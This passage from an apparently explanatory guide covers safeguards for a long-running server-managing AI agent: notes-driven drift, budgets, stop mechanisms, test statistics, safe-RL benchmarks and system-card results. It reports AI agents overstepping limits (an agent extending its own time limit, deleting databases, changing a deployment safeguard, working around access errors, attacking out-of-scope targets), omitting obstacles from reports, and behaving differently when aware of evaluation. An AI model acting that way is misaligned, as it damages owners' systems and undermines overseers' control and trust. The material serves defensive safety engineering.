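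Notes also lengthen the model's input, which might make the model less cautious regardless of their content. Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing the notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful web tasks, compared with 37% without notes and 51% with notes it had collected as it worked.

To find out why, three people read cases in which the notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the notes gave steps for completing a task but no guidance on when to leave it alone. In others, including 39% of the cases for Claude in the household test, the notes had only corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it finish a task it would previously have failed. Some of the increase therefore comes from greater competence rather than a greater willingness to do harm.

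The rate rose early and then mostly levelled off, without returning to its starting point. In the longest run, of more than 800 steps, the rate for the smaller model, Qwen3-32B, rose from about 52% to just over 55%. GPT-4o became less safe when it looked up more notes at a time. Adding records of refused requests kept the rate down, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks.

The same mechanism could affect the server agent, but the percentages don't carry over, because the server agent doesn't receive harmful requests and these models are no longer the strongest. After the agent has spent three weeks tidying up the disk, its notes may record 40 successful deletions and none of the times it decided to leave a file alone. The owner can have the agent record those times too, with the date and conditions, and remove notes that predate a major change. Restoring a snapshot of the server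 won't clear notes stored elsewhere, so the owner has to reset those separately.

### More time, more chances

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm, the total risk is 0.2% after 20 attempts and 18% after 2,000. The risk per attempt may also rise, since the agent tries the ordinary remedies first and less ordinary ones later.

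In one of OpenAI's examples, several search processes had got stuck and every command hung, so the model issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill. The command timed out and never ran. OpenAI rated the incident low severity, and its new monitoring had missed it. On the server, the same command could take down the websites, the fallback controller and the program meant to stop the agent if they all ran under the agent's account.

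### Budgets and a stop that works

A run with no natural end needs preset limits. The owner might authorise the server agent for one day at a time, with at most 72 exploratory actions. For the version with a command line, the owner might also set limits of $20 on model use and three attempts at the same repair. The agent stops when it reaches any of these limits.

A program on another machine should keep the count and renew the agent's authorisation. An agent that restarts may lose its own count, and the AI Scientist tried to extend its own time limit. If that program fails, the authorisation expires and the agent stops. Zhou and colleagues add that stopping mechanisms must survive every update to the agent, and that the agent must never treat anything it reads in a log as permission to disable them.

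Budgets limit how many chances the agent gets, but one action can still do a lot of damage before anyone reacts, as when a database disappeared within nine seconds. The owner can work out how quickly each kind of damage would reach its limit:

| Damage | Example | Time until the limit | What is fast enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost files | One command deletes a folder | Seconds at most | Only permissions that prevent it |
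| Full memory | A job takes 100 MB a second, with 3.4 GB to spare | 34 seconds | A memory quota |
| Overheating | The processor warms by 4 °C a minute from 75 °C | 2.5 minutes | An automatic check |
| Failed requests | One a minute, with 15 left in the day's budget | 15 minutes | An automatic check, or a person already watching |
| Wear | The clock stays at top speed | 40 hours | A person who looks once a day |

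An automatic stop also has to trigger early enough to allow for its own delay:

trigger = limit − speed of damage × (time to notice + time to stop)

If the server checks the temperature once a minute and the stop takes another half minute to work, the processor can warm by 6 degrees in that time, so the stop has to trigger at 79 °C. If it depended on a person who responds within 15 minutes, the trigger would have to be 21 °C, and the agent could never start. Real responses can be even slower. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after an incident in which halting an agent took about two and a half hours. Wear is the only kind of damage in the table that develops slowly enough for a delay like that.

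Background jobs the agent has started keep running after it is switched off, and a package may be left half installed. The stop procedure should therefore give the agent's current transaction a short time, perhaps 30 seconds, to finish or undo itself, then end every process the agent has started and hand over to the fallback controller. If damage could happen within that time, the procedure has to skip the wait.

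The right state to stop in depends on the system. OpenAI's monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. Pausing works well in a sandbox, where nothing gets worse while the agent waits. A drone can't pause by cutting its motors in mid-air, and the live server must keep answering requests. The server's home state was safe on day 1, but the owner should measure it again during the run because a safe stop depends on it.

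After an automatic stop, the agent should stay off until someone has found the cause. If it restarts on its own with a fresh budget, whatever caused the stop, such as a dusty fan or a misleading note in a file, will still be there.

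## Testing whether the limits hold

Somebody has to approve a run before it starts, usually based on tests in which nothing went wrong. Those tests are stronger evidence when there are more of them and when they more closely resemble the real run.

### What clean tests prove

Suppose the agent has an unknown chance p of causing permanent loss in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n clean trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit for p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

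(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After n clean trials, the owner can be 95% confident that the risk of failure per trial is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, or 46,000 for 99% confidence. If one trial fails, the owner needs about 47,000 trials in total for 95% confidence.

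The owner should fix the number of trials in advance. An agent that fails on average once in 10,000 trials has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure. But if the testers restart the count after every failure, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. Restarting the count is fair only after somebody has found and repaired the cause of the failure.

For the server, the limit was a 1% chance of permanent loss over 30 days. Showing directly that the agent stays within this limit takes 300 clean 30-day runs, which would take a month on 300 copies of the server or 25 years on one. If each trial instead takes 10 seconds, including the time to restore the copy, 100 copies can complete 30,000 trials in 50 minutes. But trials this short can't reveal damage that takes an hour to appear.

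### Where the calculation breaks

Thirty thousand consecutive minutes on one server span about 21 days and include only 21 nightly backups, so they don't count as 30,000 independent trials. If the danger arises only during a backup, 21 nights without an incident show only that the risk is below about 13% a night.

Testers can get around this by creating the dangerous condition on purpose. Suppose the disk is nearly full in one minute out of 1,000. Thirty clean trials with a nearly full disk show that the agent fails in less than about 10% of such minutes, so this hazard causes a failure in fewer than 1 in 10,000 minutes. Without creating the condition, testers would need 30,000 clean trials to show the same thing. This method only works for hazards that somebody has thought of.

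The bound also doesn't account for how bad a failure is. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, a failure that costs $100 adds an average of one cent to the cost of each action, and one that costs $1 million adds $100. The owner therefore needs more failure-free trials when the possible loss is larger.

A learning agent may also change within a week of passing its tests. The owner can switch learning off and repeat the tests after each update. If the agent has to keep learning while in use, each trial should be a complete learning run, like the 10,000 runs in which Fiedler and colleagues found SafeOpt's failures.

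Testing the parts that don't learn often takes fewer tests than testing the whole system. Suppose 3,000 tests without a failure show that the action filter misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous actions, and 600 restores without a failure show that the backup fails less than once in 200. If the two fail independently, fewer than 1 in 200,000 dangerous actions cause permanent loss. Showing that directly would take 600,000 tests instead of 3,600. However, the combined figure holds with only 90% confidence, because either bound could be wrong.

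The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the filter and the backups fail independently, since a full disk might crash the filter and also stop the backups. If just 1% of the filter's failures have a cause that also ruins the backup, the figure worsens to about 1 in 67,000.

### Benchmarks for learning agents

Researchers compare learning methods in simulation, where accidents do no real damage. In Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released in 2019, a robot has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target while avoiding hazards such as danger areas, fragile vases and moving objects. Combining these three goals with three robots and two densities of hazards gives 18 tasks. The layout changes for every attempt, so an agent can't memorise a safe path.

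Each step with an unsafe contact has a cost of 1, and the original experiments set the limit at an average of 25 per attempt of 1,000 steps. Ray and colleagues measured the reward and cost of the final policy, and the average cost per step over all of training. An agent that became careful only after thousands of collisions would have a higher average over training, even if its final policy met the limit.

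They compared ordinary PPO with a version that adjusts a penalty for damage, as in a constrained MDP, and with CPO, which calculates a new penalty at every update. The results are relative to ordinary PPO:

| Method | Reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost per step in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with adjustable penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

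The adjustable penalty cut both cost and reward during training by about three quarters. The four-legged robot earned almost no reward with this method, although ordinary PPO had taught it to walk.

Even a perfect score would not justify running the agent on a real system, because an agent that stays exactly at the limit for 10 million training steps still makes an unsafe contact in 250,000 of them. A light touch also counts the same as a crash, so the score doesn't show how severe those contacts were.

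*Safety Gymnasium*, a successor from 2023, adds tasks with several agents and tasks where an agent has only visual input. It includes 16 algorithms for comparison. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics* introduces safe-control-gym, which covers conventional controllers as well as learning agents. *Benchmarking Safety Performance in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes separate safety measures for training and testing.

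More recent results suggest that safety doesn't always reduce reward. SafeExplorer, for example, earned at least as much reward as PPO with far fewer falls, probably because a robot that falls also stops collecting reward. But a fair count of its falls has to include those that happened while training its recovery controller.

### Tests of destructive actions

To test a language-model agent, developers give it tasks in which an easy route would destroy something. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives the example of a request to "clean the folder", which can lead an agent to run a command that deletes far more than the user meant. OpenAI had noticed that its programming models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during a task. It therefore trained the model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the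 model for leaving them alone.

A new test measured whether models preserved users' changes and avoided destructive actions. OwnYourAI, a vendor that republished the scores, lists 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex and 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex. If these are pass rates, the newer model still failed about one case in eight.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a broader test in simulated workplaces, with applications for email, browsing, sales and project management. The instructions are ambiguous, some resources look alike and the permissions are complicated, but every task has a safe solution. The table shows how often the models caused different kinds of harm, with the last column for Astra when it also had instructions on when to ask the user for approval:

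| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra with approval instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended harm | 18.8% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

This is a large improvement, but an observed rate of zero doesn't mean there is no risk. Suppose the server's language-model agent gets one ambiguous clean-up job a day. To keep the chance of permanent loss below 1% over 30 days, the agent must cause such a loss in no more than one job in 3,000, and showing that takes about 9,000 tests with no permanent loss.

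An agent that respects limits in one test may not respect them in another. Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer's decision to reject an action. But when it met an ordinary barrier, such as an "access denied" error, it looked for a workaround in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. Most of these situations were low-stakes, but the accident at PocketOS also began with a credential that didn't work.

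OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its own past programming tasks up to the last turn and let each model continue from there, while another model simulated the tools. A monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged Astra 34 times, or about once in 1,600 tasks, and Sol 73 times. In one case, Astra changed a safeguard that allowed deployment only from the main branch of the code.

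The simulation seems fairly realistic. When a model had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. But the monitor relies partly on Astra's written reasoning, which OpenAI found reveals less about misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning does. So flags could have dropped partly because the monitor missed more misbehaviour.

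According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the GPT-6.2 models OpenAI released in November did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Anyone signing off a run should therefore check the logs as well as the agent's own account.

AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos attempted destructive behaviour at a rate of 0.3%, and describes the model as less destructive than Claude Opus 4.6, which deleted the PocketOS database. That rate can't be compared directly with OpenAI's because the tasks and definitions differ.

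### Fault drills

Tests of the agent leave open whether the safeguards will work when something breaks. In a fault drill, the owner breaks something on purpose and times the response. Wang and colleagues tested SOL this way with false readings and a stalled model. For the server, the drills might be:

| Drill | What should happen | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Feed the filter an impossible temperature, then one stuck at 60 °C, then none | The fallback controller takes over | 2 minutes, because the processor could overheat in 2.5 |
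| Fill the disk while the agent is changing a configuration | The websites stay up, and the system can still log and undo the change | 10 minutes to reach the home state |
| Cut off the mentor for an hour | The agent leaves the question open, and the fallback controller runs the server | The agent must wait the full hour |
| Trigger the stop while background jobs are multiplying | Every process the agent started ends, and none comes back | 30 seconds |
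| Restore the latest backup to an empty machine | The websites start and sample files open | As long as the owner can afford to be offline |

The mentor drill should also include automatic replies, such as an out-of-office message. In simulated security tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra often asked for permission. But OpenAI reports that the model sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, in some cases after recognising them as automated.

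The measured stopping times may change the limits. The automatic stop at 79 °C assumed that stopping takes half a minute. If it takes two minutes in a drill, the trigger has to drop to 73 °C. The owner should use the slowest time, not the average. After 59 drills, the owner can be 95% confident that at least 95% of stops will be no slower than the slowest drill. Ten successful stops are much weaker evidence, since they are still consistent with a failure rate of 26%.

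Restoring a backup often takes longer than people expect. At 100 megabytes a second, restoring 400 gigabytes takes 67 minutes, so a full restore can't return the server to its home state within the required 10 minutes. The owner needs snapshots to meet that limit and backups for worse losses.

Past incidents also make good tests. OpenAI tested its monitor for long runs by replaying a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions.

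The drills should start on a copy of the server, because a failed drill can do real damage. The owner should then repeat the harmless drills on the live server at a quiet hour, since a copy won't reveal problems specific to the live server, such as an expired backup account.

### Conditions that no test contained

An agent in use will meet conditions that nobody thought to include in any of these tests. OpenAI devoted a section of its GPT-5.6 system card to avoiding accidental data destruction, but after the release the model wiped users' home directories in "a handful" of cases, according to The Decoder. In those cases, it was running without a sandbox and made a mistake in changing the setting for a temporary folder.

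Small differences in the instructions can also change a test's result. In the AI Security Institute's tests, Astra attacked simulated targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

An agent may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, found that 41% to 51% of samples of Astra's reasoning referred to being evaluated, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own short evaluation were not substantial evidence either way. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, Astra showed awareness of being tested in only 9.6% of runs. Its advantage over Sol remained when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown this awareness.

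It is best to follow the tests with a period of limited, supervised use that is widened in stages. After adding new alignment tests that a model had to pass before internal use, OpenAI restricted Astra for a time before making it more widely available to staff as a programming agent. The company's monitoring system alerts people who can stop the work. A developer may also decide at the end of this process not to release a model. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reports that OpenAI decided in September not to release the next Astra model because it didn't stay within the scope of its tasks.

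Supervised use is mainly useful for revealing unfamiliar conditions, which the owner can then add to the tests. It can't prove that disasters are rare, since 30 days without one are still consistent with a risk of nearly 10% a day. It also can't prevent damage that happens faster than the supervisor can react, so the permissions and backups have to work before supervised use starts.

The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical rule, helps the owner judge how often new kinds of situation will appear. If the owner has logged 1,000 situations and 20 kinds have appeared exactly once, about 2% of future situations will be of a kind not yet seen. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, so the owner has to start a new log after a major change.

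Before signing, the owner can check each claim against the evidence it needs:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The risk is below 1 in 10,000 per action | About 30,000 independent clean trials of the same version under realistic conditions |
| The chance of permanent loss in 30 days is below 1% | 300 complete clean runs, or tested safeguards with no shared cause of failure |
| The agent learns within its cost budget | A count of all damage from the first training step, including any training of its safeguards |
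| The filter works | Tests with dangerous actions and with false, stuck and missing readings |
| The agent waits for the mentor | Drills with no reply and with automatic replies |
| The stop is fast enough | At least 59 timed drills, all within the time the limits allow |
| Lost data can come back | A timed restore to an empty machine, with files opened to check them |
| The tests resemble real use | A period of supervised use in which new kinds of situation have become rare |
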